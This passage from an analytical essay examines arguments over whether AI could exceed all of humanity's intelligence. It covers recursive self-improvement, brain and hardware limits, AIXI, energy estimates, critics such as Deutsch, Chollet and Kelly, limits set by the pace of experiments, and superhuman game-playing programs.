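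Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom object that intelligent life may have needed extraordinary luck, since any intelligent observers would find that it had evolved on their own planet, however rare such planets are. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers partly accepts this objection and gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role. He also agrees with them that intelligence in octopuses, which evolved separately, is some evidence that more than luck was involved.

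The extension premise depends on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible, because a perfect emulation of an average brain is an average mind. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. An opponent has to argue that human intelligence is at or near a limit, or that humans can build minds as intelligent as their own but no more intelligent. Chalmers finds both possible but not very plausible, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound.

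Amplification is the weakest step. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), an endless series of generations adds only about 21% in total.

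Chalmers thinks it more likely that small gains in design ability lead to large gains in what gets designed. He argues that the difference between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is thin evidence, because one brilliant first invention doesn't show that the next ones will come as easily. Chalmers concedes that he has no "knockdown argument" that AI++ is possible.

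He also reports a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences proposed. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, probably because pupils' brains limit what teaching can do. Software designers can change the equivalent limits in their systems, so the parody is less damaging to Good's argument than it first looks. It still shows that the argument's form does not guarantee its conclusion.

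Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. The connection is plausible for task execution, because better programmers can build systems that do better on tasks with a clear test. It is much less certain for open-ended discovery, because a system could keep getting better at writing training code without getting better at recognising a fruitful concept. Chalmers calls the strength of such correlations an open question.

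Chalmers compares AI+ and AI++ with the most intelligent individual human, so AI+ could still fall well short of the whole species, though AI++ probably would not. Eight billion mice could not do the work of one physicist, because no way of organising them would enable them to do algebra. If a system were as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, extra people would presumably help humanity just as little. The comparison is a bit unfair to humans, because language and writing let them build up knowledge that no single person has.

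### One brain and eight billion

A more concrete reason to expect room above us is that the human brain has specific limits. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists several and compares them with computers, taking the computer figures from Bostrom's 2014 book.

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Components | About 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between them) | No fixed limit |
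| Switching rate | At most some hundreds of times a second | About 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, for optical signals |
| Power | About 20 watts | Whatever its owners can supply |
| Size | Has to fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse |

AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, adds that human brains evolved under pressures that engineers do not face. Energy use mattered more, and childbirth limited the size of the head.

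The speed ratios, roughly ten million for switching and a million for signals, overstate the computer's advantage. A brain's synapses all work in parallel, while one clock cycle of a processor completes only a small step of a calculation. A large language model needs many billions of these steps to produce one word.

A bigger problem here is that humanity already avoids some of these limits, such as the size of the skull, by having many brains. Eight billion people have about 8 × 10²⁰ neurons between them. But extra people can't speed up a single train of thought, or make two people exchange ideas faster than they can talk or read. A proof with a thousand steps, where each step takes a day and needs the result of the one before, would take nearly three years however many mathematicians helped. A system that thought a thousand times faster would finish it in a day.

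The brain's limits put humanity at a disadvantage on long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, but much less so on work that can easily be divided among many people. Software's speed advantage applies to the thinking part of discovery as well as to set tasks, but not to the years it may take to find out whether a new concept is useful.

AI Impacts also points out that people are already near the ceiling on some tasks. They can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and software could write down a phone number faster or more cheaply than a careful person, but not much better. In Go, however, programs have played far better than people. Any standard based on "virtually all tasks" depends on how many tasks are like Go and how many are like writing down a phone number, and AI Impacts says it has not seen a careful accounting of this.

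Even if a greater intelligence is physically possible, people may not be able to build one. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall with every drop where it was at Niagara Falls over the past ten minutes. This waterfall is physically possible, since it has just happened, but nobody may ever be able to reproduce it on purpose. AI Impacts argues that the waterfall is so difficult because someone would have to specify and control an enormous number of particles exactly, whereas many different arrangements would produce an intelligent system. Existing AI systems also already perform many human-like tasks at some level.

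### What copying and speed add

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Today's language models can take in several books in seconds |
| Processing speed | More computing power gives faster steps, or more steps at the same time |
| Memory | A system can keep far more in mind at once, and today's systems have already memorised large parts of the internet |
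| Substrate independence | A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer |
| Lossless copying | Operators can copy a system together with everything it has learned, and can pause or restore the copies |
| Shared experience | Copies can pool records of what they did, and identical copies can pool the learning signal itself |

Besides the speed and memory that would help a single system, many systems could be copied and share what they learn, which would remove obstacles that make large human groups inefficient. A hospital cannot duplicate its best surgeon, and training another takes more than a decade. If a thousand copies of a legal assistant each handled different cases for a day and pooled what they learned, each could in the best case start the next morning with a thousand days' experience. The best case may be rare, since Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone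 else's decisions can be insufficient for learning how to decide.

Copies could also organise themselves differently. People communicate slowly, so large organisations need layers of managers. If each manager can deal with eight people, a hierarchy that covers eight billion needs about eleven layers. If each layer passes on 90% of what matters in the reports it receives, only about 31% of what matters in a report from the bottom reaches the top. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee directly, which would reduce the need for layers. The whole-species threshold assumes that humanity is well organised, but good organisation wouldn't remove the limit on how much each person can read.

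This is why Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least for groups of AI systems. They imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to deny that such a group would be superintelligent. They think it matters more whether computing power can keep growing for long enough.

Chalmers uses a similar argument against critics who think human thought is already close to the best possible. He argues that a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years would be far beyond us, even if it had only the kinds of thoughts humans can have. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so the project's members would have had to think about 160 million times faster to finish in one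 second. The example also leaves out most of the project's work. Its staff built factories and reactors to produce uranium and plutonium, and no increase in thinking speed would have compressed that into a second.

Running more copies of a system also doesn't guarantee better ideas. Suppose a thousand researchers with different training and interests each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the idea a field needs. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A thousand copies of one system might do as well if the system is capable of finding the idea and random variation leads each copy to try a different approach. But if the system's training keeps it from ever considering the idea, adding copies won't help, because each one has zero chance of finding it.

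Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human groups mainly to working in parallel and to the diversity that comes with specialisation. Copies of an AI system can work in parallel straight away. Whether a group of near-identical language models can also get the benefits of diversity is an open research question, they write, and today's groups of AI agents often gain from parallel work but not from specialisation. However, copies don't have to stay identical. Developers could give each one the equivalent of many lifetimes of different experience, then run as many copies of each specialist as they need. That could work, but a person or system would have to know which kinds of variety are worth producing.

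Genewein and colleagues describe a different doubt, raised by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. People can process far more internally than they can say or hear, and he argues that this bottleneck forces them to build compact models of the world and of each other. Machines that exchange huge amounts of raw data may never need such abstractions and so may never learn to form them. If he is right, the speed that helps software at set tasks could hinder it in discovery. Models trained on human writing do seem able to reason with human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

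On balance, the digital advantages strongly support the claim that software can outdo humanity at carrying out tasks that can be divided into parts a verifier can check. They would also help with discovery by allowing more and faster attempts, but they would not improve the quality of those attempts.

### The top of the scale

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, is a mathematical definition and not a program that anyone can run. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, AIXI works like this:

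1. It treats every computable environment, including the environment's rule for giving rewards, as a hypothesis about the world it is in.
2. It gives simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability, which halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for the hypothesis.
3. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others.
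4. For every possible plan, it works out the average future reward across all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the first action of the best plan.
5. It observes the result and goes back to step 3.

A toy case has a hundred rounds, two buttons and only two hypotheses. The right button always gives 0.7 points. Under the simpler hypothesis, which is 3 bits long, the left button gives 1 point half the time. Under the other, which is 5 bits long, it gives 1 point every time. The two extra bits make the second hypothesis a quarter as likely as the first, so the starting probabilities are 80% and 20%.

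If there were only one round, the left button would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6 points, and AIXI would press the right one. With a hundred rounds, trying the left button is worthwhile. If it always gives a point, AIXI gains 30 extra points over the game. If it doesn't, AIXI finds out after two presses on average and has lost about 0.4 points. So AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so, and stops when exploring no longer helps.

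No agent, including a perfectly organised humanity, can have a higher average score than AIXI under the same weights. To equal it, people would have to make no avoidable mistake of inference or planning in any computable environment, and they obviously make many. Some programs approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power and time. Since humanity's score is below AIXI's, a good enough approximation would score higher than humanity. How far the scale extends above humanity depends on the weights, and Leike and Hutter showed that choosing them is a serious problem. A higher score also need not mean better performance on the problems people care about.

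An obvious objection is that nobody can build AIXI. Its definition requires probabilities over all programs, including those that run forever without producing a result, and no general procedure can identify those programs. More exotic hardware is unlikely to help. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) explains the physical Church–Turing thesis, according to which a physical system can calculate only what an ordinary computer could given enough time and memory. A quantum computer can do some calculations much faster, but even throwing entangled particles into a black hole and decoding the radiation would compute nothing that an ordinary computer couldn't. Nobody can prove the thesis, but Fox argues that current physics supports it.

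The approximations to AIXI are computable, but the brute-force ones are far too slow to use. If a program tries every hypothesis up to a given length, each extra bit of length roughly doubles the number it must try. Ten billion times more computing power would let it consider hypotheses only about 33 bits longer, before counting the time each one takes to run. AIXI is therefore proof that the top of the scale of intelligence is above humanity, but not that anything we could build would get far up that scale. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large model to predict a very broad collection of data can count as a limited approximation of the same ideal, and that developers can add planning on top. But they describe the theoretical case for reaching superintelligence with current methods as neither complete nor conclusive.

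AIXI belongs mostly on the task-execution side. Its environment supplies the reward, so someone else has in effect provided the verifier. It also starts with every concept a program can express and never has to invent one, whereas any real system begins with a limited vocabulary. Genewein and colleagues discuss a variant that seeks knowledge instead of reward, choosing the actions it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. It would pick its own experiments, which is closer to discovery, but its objective doesn't require it to produce explanations that others can learn from.

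### The computing power of eight billion brains

The remaining argument is physical. If a computer that matched all human brains together would need more energy than is physically available, the other arguments would hardly matter.

Carlsmith's count gives a brain 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each passes on about one signal a second and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common round estimate. Nobody knows how much of the detail inside a synapse matters for thinking, so a reasonable range is more like 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At the middle estimate, eight billion brains perform

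$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{15} = 8 \times 10^{24}$$

operations a second.

A data-centre AI chip of the mid-2020s performs very roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. These are round figures, but the uncertainty about the brain is so large that more precise ones would make little difference.

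| Operations per second in one brain | Chips needed to match 8 billion brains | Power needed | Compared with world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 40 million | 60 gigawatts | About 2% |
| 10¹⁵ | 4 billion | 6 terawatts | About 1.7 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 400 billion | 600 terawatts | About 170 times |

At the middle estimate, matching humanity's total brain computation with this hardware would take more electricity than the world produces. Matching DeepMind's hypothetical group of 30,000 experts would take only 15,000 chips and about 23 megawatts, which one ordinary data centre could provide.

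The 6 terawatts reflect the inefficiency of current chips and not a law of nature. Eight billion brains run on about 160 gigawatts, nearly forty times less. The physical limits are much further away still. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules at room temperature}$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. If every operation erases a thousand bits, the computation done by all human brains needs at least 23 megawatts, about 260,000 times less than the chips use. Bremermann's limit, which follows from relativity and quantum mechanics, caps processing at about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of matter. At that limit, one kilogram could process more than 10²² times as much as all human brains.

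The speed of light is a more practical constraint. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, and in that time a 2-gigahertz processor completes more than 130 million cycles. A planet-sized system would therefore have to do most of its thinking locally and exchange results between distant parts occasionally, much as humanity does.

A sceptic can fairly object that nobody knows how to build computers that come close to the Landauer or Bremermann limits, and that computers may stop improving long before they reach them. The limits show only that physics allows far more computation than the human total. Genewein and colleagues add that such bounds don't help much in predicting whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as stop ageing. Slow experiments, imprecise measurements and slow construction may hold it back long before the physical limits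 do.

Intelligence also depends on the algorithm, so four billion chips running a poor one would achieve very little. Current AI methods may need more computation than a brain does to learn the same thing, in which case the table is too optimistic. It could just as well be too pessimistic, because eight billion brains use much of their computation to control bodies, recognise faces and work out things that other people already know. A system that avoided the duplication might match humanity's achievements with a small fraction of humanity's computation.

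Human history gives some idea of how loose the connection is. In an exchange that Chalmers recounts, the economist Robin Hanson observes that the intelligence of human communities has risen over the last 100,000 years by something like the difference between a mouse and a human. Much of that rise came from culture. This calculation would give a brain from the start of that period much the same 10¹⁵ as a brain today.

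## Arguments that humanity is at or near a ceiling

Culture has greatly expanded what people know and can do, though their brains have changed little, and some thinkers conclude that nothing lies beyond human understanding. If they are right, software could think faster than people but could never understand anything that people couldn't. Other sceptics accept that software could become cleverer than people but doubt that it would achieve much more, because they don't think a lack of intelligence is what limits human achievement.

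### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If Rees means that our brains are too slow or hold too little, Deutsch replies that people can make up the difference with pencil and paper or with computers, as they have for centuries. Rees may instead mean that some other being could understand things that people could not, even with unlimited help of that kind. Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world cannot be explained, which he considers no better than appealing to the supernatural. He calls people universal explainers, and guesses that any machine that really thinks would be one too.

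This conclusion is about reach, meaning everything a mind could understand given enough time and memory. Two mathematicians can have the same reach even if one takes forty years to prove what the other proves in an afternoon.

Deutsch's treatment of the second reading has a gap, because something we cannot explain could still have an explanation that some other being can grasp. Deutsch could answer that any explanation can be written out as a series of steps, and people can follow steps. But people can follow steps without understanding them. A patient six-year-old could work through the logic of a computer chip by hand, one operation at a time, with no idea what the chip was for. The answer therefore works only if a person can always get from following an explanation to understanding it. It is hard to see how anyone could test this, since people can't name an idea that no person can have.

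Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, separates the claim that there is a universal level of learning ability from the claim that humans have reached it. Deutsch's argument combines the two. Hall borrows the idea of a universal level from computing. A pocket calculator can do only certain sums, but above a fairly low threshold, every computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A learning system at Hall's universal level could keep improving itself without limit.

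Hall starts with the evidence against such a level. Every known animal has a ceiling. Chimpanzees learn many things but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and human adults settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world. Early AI programs also had limits. Those that learned from experience could not learn outside the area their programmers had chosen, and programs meant to improve themselves, such as Lenat's AM and Eurisko, eventually stopped making progress. Any system might be expected to have a ceiling, because it has to favour some kinds of pattern to learn quickly, which makes other kinds harder for it to learn.

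Hall still thinks the case in favour is stronger. Evolution also works by trial and error, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, yet when he wrote there were about 100,000 chimpanzees, and about that many humans were born every eight hours. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, but their technology hardly changed in 100,000 years. He infers that our ancestors crossed a threshold that other species did not.

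The argument Hall finds most compelling is that a scientific community can get past a way of thinking that might trap an individual for a whole career. Its members have many different leanings, and sooner or later someone's leanings suit the problem, as Alfred Wegener's did when he proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Hall sees no upper limit to what science can learn this way. He suggests that the average person may be just below the universal level even though the community has reached it.

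So Hall's case is strongest for the whole species, which is the relevant comparison here. But the only evidence is that science hasn't hit a limit in the few centuries since it began, which doesn't show that no limit exists.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, denies that humans are fully general. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so one counterexample is enough to show that humans are not. Programs have worked out passwords from the sound of typing and estimated people's age, sex and smoking status from photographs of the back of the eye, and he doubts that any unaided person could learn to do either. He also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, which relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts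 of the picture. If a surgeon scrambled a baby's fibres into a new, fixed order, the signals would contain the same information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people. A program that made no assumptions about which fibres were neighbours would learn equally well with either order.

Deutsch could accept all these examples, because they are about skills, and his claim is about explanations. People can't read someone's age from a retina, but they wrote the program that does and can investigate how it works. The examples still count in a comparison with humanity, because the whole-species threshold compares software with people working without modern AI. They count towards task execution, since researchers chose the problems and can check the answers, but they may be weak evidence. Yampolskiy thinks a single system with all the AI abilities of 2020 would have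 outperformed any person on average across all possible problems, but "perhaps not humanity as a whole".

Even if Deutsch's argument is entirely correct, software could still think much faster than people. Hall predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times faster than a person on hardware of the same price, assuming that computing power per dollar doubles every year. It could read a book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Many such minds could pass the whole-species threshold without having any thought that a person could not have.

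Universality therefore matters mainly for open-ended discovery, where it would limit how strange the results could be but not how quickly they came. Deutsch's views give more reason to doubt that software will make discoveries at all. He expects the ability to explain to arrive in one jump from something much less powerful, and he thinks that getting better at imitating people brings a machine no closer to it. If so, steady gains at set tasks are very weak evidence of how far off that jump is.

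### Intelligence as a property of civilisation

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argues in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a long response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes much of the essay.

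According to Chollet, intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together, so improving the brain alone soon exposes a bottleneck elsewhere. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet* episode, he says that many people today are probably as clever as Einstein was, but are like Einstein in his days as a patent clerk and have never met the right problem at the right time. He argues that individuals can solve only fairly narrow problems, and that civilisation solves the larger ones through a network of brains, books, computers and institutions. In the essay he concludes that no single AI will be able to build an AI greater than itself, just as no single person can.

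MIRI responds that the same reasoning would show that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and even the cleverest have never built a rocket. The achievements of geniuses are a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design, and Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than average.

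MIRI also gives two examples of a single mind beating the combined efforts of many. After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero surpassed all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations. Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum, led by four chess masters. MIRI takes these examples as a sign that human brains combine badly because speech is a slow way to connect them.

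Both examples come from games with fixed rules, so they support the case for task execution much more than the case for discovery. MIRI sees no sharp difference between learning Go and learning to do science, since civilisation also taught itself. But civilisation had to learn by experimenting on the world, which is far slower than checking who won a game of Go. The chess match is also an unfair test of humanity, because few of the players can have been near Kasparov's strength, and a well-organised humanity would have let him choose the moves.

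Chollet further argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over every possible problem. MIRI answers with a series of methods for predicting a sequence of heads and tails. One of them is Laplace's rule of succession. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

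$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

For example, after four heads and no tails, it gives heads a probability of 5/6. The table shows roughly how often three predictors would guess right in the long run if each always guessed the side it gave the higher probability.

| Predictor | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
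| Always guesses heads | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| A person looking for patterns | 73% | 93% | 100% | 50% |

Each predictor handles more kinds of sequence than the one above it, and none does worse on the fair coin as a result. The theorem is still true, because it weights every possible sequence equally, and nearly all of those have no pattern. The real world is full of patterns, so one mind can be more general than another in any sense that matters in practice.

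Chollet's evidence about science is harder to answer. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he calls science the closest thing we have to a superhuman AI that improves itself, because science leads to better technology and better technology speeds up science. Yet he says this loop has produced only linear growth in output, even though science consumes exponentially growing resources. As support, he cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of discoveries from the past century or more, and the ratings showed no upward trend.

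MIRI broadly agrees that recent progress has been linear, but attributes this to human bureaucracy and to every new scientist having to learn everything from scratch. Chollet thinks each field gets harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Harder problems would slow software down too, whereas software could avoid the bureaucracy and copy what it had learned. But avoiding bureaucracy would help software less than it might seem, because the whole-species threshold compares it with a well-organised humanity, which would also be free of that bureaucracy.

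None of this puts a ceiling at the level of humanity. Chollet's argument is a reason to compare software with civilisation rather than one brain, and to expect gradual progress. It applies mostly to discovery, since he grants that explosive improvement within a specific area is probably possible to some extent. In a 2019 paper that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet wrote that there is no prior reason to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound, and that people may build systems more intelligent than we are.

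Chollet has since turned to building and measuring general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thinks that making models larger has run its course and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, a March 2026 podcast episode, covers his attempt to build intelligence from first principles and his new test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of game-like puzzles that a system has to work out as it plays. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that, when the test came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. It would be progress in task execution, because the puzzles' designers decide in advance what counts as solving them.

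### Many kinds of thinking

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and can't be measured on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus from least to most intelligent. He expects AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than us at some things and worse at others. He points out that machines as a group can already beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He thinks the same will be true of minds because engineers always have to make trade-offs, so a device that does everything won't be the best at any one thing.

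The trade-off is real for a single mechanism, but a system can contain many mechanisms, such as a chess engine for chess and a protein model for proteins. Genewein and colleagues count millions of copies of a model as one system, and there is no obvious reason to exclude copies that specialise. Humanity is itself a collection of specialists, so a fair comparison would allow the software to include different kinds of minds too.

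Kelly is right that there may be no clear winner if each side does better at some things. But we don't need a single scale to compare them if one side does better at nearly everything. We can see that a horse is physically stronger and faster than a mouse without knowing how to weigh running against lifting.

Kelly also asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argues that intelligence presumably has a limit, because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity are finite as far as science knows, and that people have no evidence that the limit is far above them. MIRI calls this kind of reasoning "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova has a finite temperature, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it. Intelligence could have a limit and still go far beyond the human level, and the physical bounds on computation are far above anything human brains do. The known weaknesses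 of human brains, such as slow signals and a small working memory, also make it unlikely that people are at the maximum.

Kelly predicts that AI will have an uneven advantage in executing tasks, which is roughly what it has today. His view is fairly encouraging about discovery, because he expects alien kinds of mind to ask questions that no human would ask. He thinks a superhuman AI is very unlikely, but concedes that it is possible and that he could be wrong.

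### Problems where more thinking barely helps

A system could be far more intelligent than any expert and still do no better than the expert on some tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many practical tasks involve uncertainty that no amount of reasoning can remove. Their main examples are forecasting political events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), applies their argument to societies, markets and ecosystems. He writes that crime statistics can show where crime is more likely, but that no system could predict who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has reliable data on what everyone is feeling and doing.

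The scoring of forecasts shows how this works. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast $q$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability, given all the available information, is $p$, then the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q-o)^2\right] = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Part of a forecaster's average error score comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and is the same for everyone. Only the rest depends on skill. Suppose that the true probability of an event is 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average. A human expert who says 60% scores 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. The perfect forecaster beats the expert by only 0.01, so a tournament made up of questions like this one would need more than 300 of them to tell the two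 apart with reasonable confidence. A tie between people and software in a smaller tournament would therefore be weak evidence that they were equally good.

However, $p$ depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that the events with a 70% probability are of two equally common kinds, one with a 95% probability and the other with 45%. A forecaster who can tell them apart scores about 0.15, well below the supposed minimum of 0.21. Weather forecasters have made such gains for decades with satellites and better simulations, even though the atmosphere is chaotic. Software that could read every local newspaper and company report might do the same for politics or business, until it ran out of recorded information.

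The persuasion example applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Someone with a good reason to refuse may do so however good the argument is, but much persuasion, such as asking for donations to charity, doesn't require people to act against their own interests.

Heylighen adds that any realistic situation allows more possible plans than a computer made of every particle in the universe could check. This rules out a perfect planner, but people face the same difficulty, and software would only have to handle it better than they do.

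Irreducible uncertainty mainly limits task execution. It increases the number of tasks on which, as in noughts and crosses, nobody can do much better than a good human. It also affects discovery, though less obviously. Nobody can reliably predict which new concepts will prove fruitful, and if the information needed to predict this doesn't exist yet, a superintelligence might be hardly better than a good scientist at choosing among them.

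### The pace of the world

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading the existing papers and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. That takes more experiments, and experiments on living cells can't be rushed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles, and building one takes years. Simulations help narrow down the options, but they are faster than reality only because they leave things out, and someone has to check them against the real system, which can't be sped up.

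The effect on the overall pace is easy to calculate. If a fraction $f$ of a project's time goes on things that cannot be hurried and software does the rest $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of clinical trials. If software does all the other work a thousand times faster, the drug still takes just over six years, so the project is about 1.7 times faster. However fast the software works, the overall speedup can never exceed $1/f$, where $f$ is the fraction of the original time spent waiting for things like trial results. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence should finish perhaps ten or more times faster than a large group of experts. That is impossible on a project where more than a tenth of the time is waiting, unless the software also shortens the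 wait.

Unavoidable waiting may take up much less of the time in AI research. MIRI guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments, progress might be 50 times faster, which corresponds to an $f$ of about 2% in the formula. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, based partly on the idea that the researchers would switch to smaller experiments that finished sooner.

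Better thinking can also shorten the wait for experimental results. Suppose that one of 1,024 ingredients is making a product toxic, and that a test takes a month but works on any mixture. Testing the ingredients one after another would take more than forty years on average. Testing half of the remaining suspects each time would take ten months. A cleverer experimenter would give each ingredient a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, the first containing every ingredient whose first digit is 1, the second every ingredient whose second digit is 1, and so on. All ten tests could run at once, and after a month the toxic mixtures would show which digits of the toxic ingredient's number are 1. Intelligence would have cut the time by a factor of about 500, but no amount of it could cut the time to less than a month. Real experiments are rarely this tidy, so the saving would usually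 be smaller.

Slow experiments reduce the lead software could have over humanity but don't prevent one, because humanity has to wait for experiments too. This assumes that both have the same access to laboratories and factories. Software that had to persuade people to run every experiment might have better ideas than humanity and still learn less.

In a related argument, Heylighen attributes the recent jump in AI's abilities to its absorbing knowledge that people had already produced. Over thousands of years, billions of people observed the world, tested their ideas and condensed the results into concepts and laws. Developers could then train models on the written record. Now that models have taken in most of it, he expects further training on the same material to bring diminishing returns. A system that rewrites its own code might run more efficiently, but this would teach it nothing about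 the world beyond the data it already has.

AlphaGo Zero shows that software can go far beyond human knowledge without human examples, but the rules of Go gave it unlimited reliable feedback, which biology and economics do not provide. Heylighen accepts that neural networks can find patterns in good data that people have missed, such as the molecular factors behind different cancers. He thinks that people, using AI, robots and scientific instruments, are best placed to gather the necessary data because they bring intuition and values to the work. His claim that no AI system could gather it on its own is harder to defend over a century, because King's robot scientist Adam already chose and ran its own experiments, and a later system might control thousands of laboratories.

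The time it takes to get results from the world limits discovery much more than it limits the execution of set tasks. Many of these tasks, such as writing software or proving a theorem, need no experiments, and a verifier can check the result within seconds or hours. A new scientific concept may need decades of use before anyone can judge its value. If each concept needed twenty years, software could try out a million at once, but only five rounds, each building on the results of the last, would fit in a century.

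## What measured performance on set tasks shows

Software overtook people earliest on tasks where a verifier can judge the result quickly and with almost no effort. Board games are the clearest case. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, four games to one. The following year DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's self-play method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). After about four hours of chess training, it overtook Stockfish, a program already far better than any person.

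These matches compared software with the best individuals or with other programs, but in chess the result very probably holds for the whole species. Chess ratings are designed so that a player rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5. The best programs have ratings roughly 700 points above the highest that any person has reached. At that distance, the person can expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. The figure is rough because people and programs mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions. A committee of grandmasters would play better than its strongest member, but there is no sign that consultation is worth anything like 700 points.

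A program can be superhuman on average and still have a serious weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that normally beats professionals. Researchers had trained another program to search for KataGo's weaknesses, and it found that KataGo often failed to protect a large ring of its own stones from capture. Pelrine learned to exploit this weakness and played without a computer's help. His method wouldn't count for the human side under the whole-species threshold, because it came from modern AI.

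### Contests, hard mathematics and unfamiliar games

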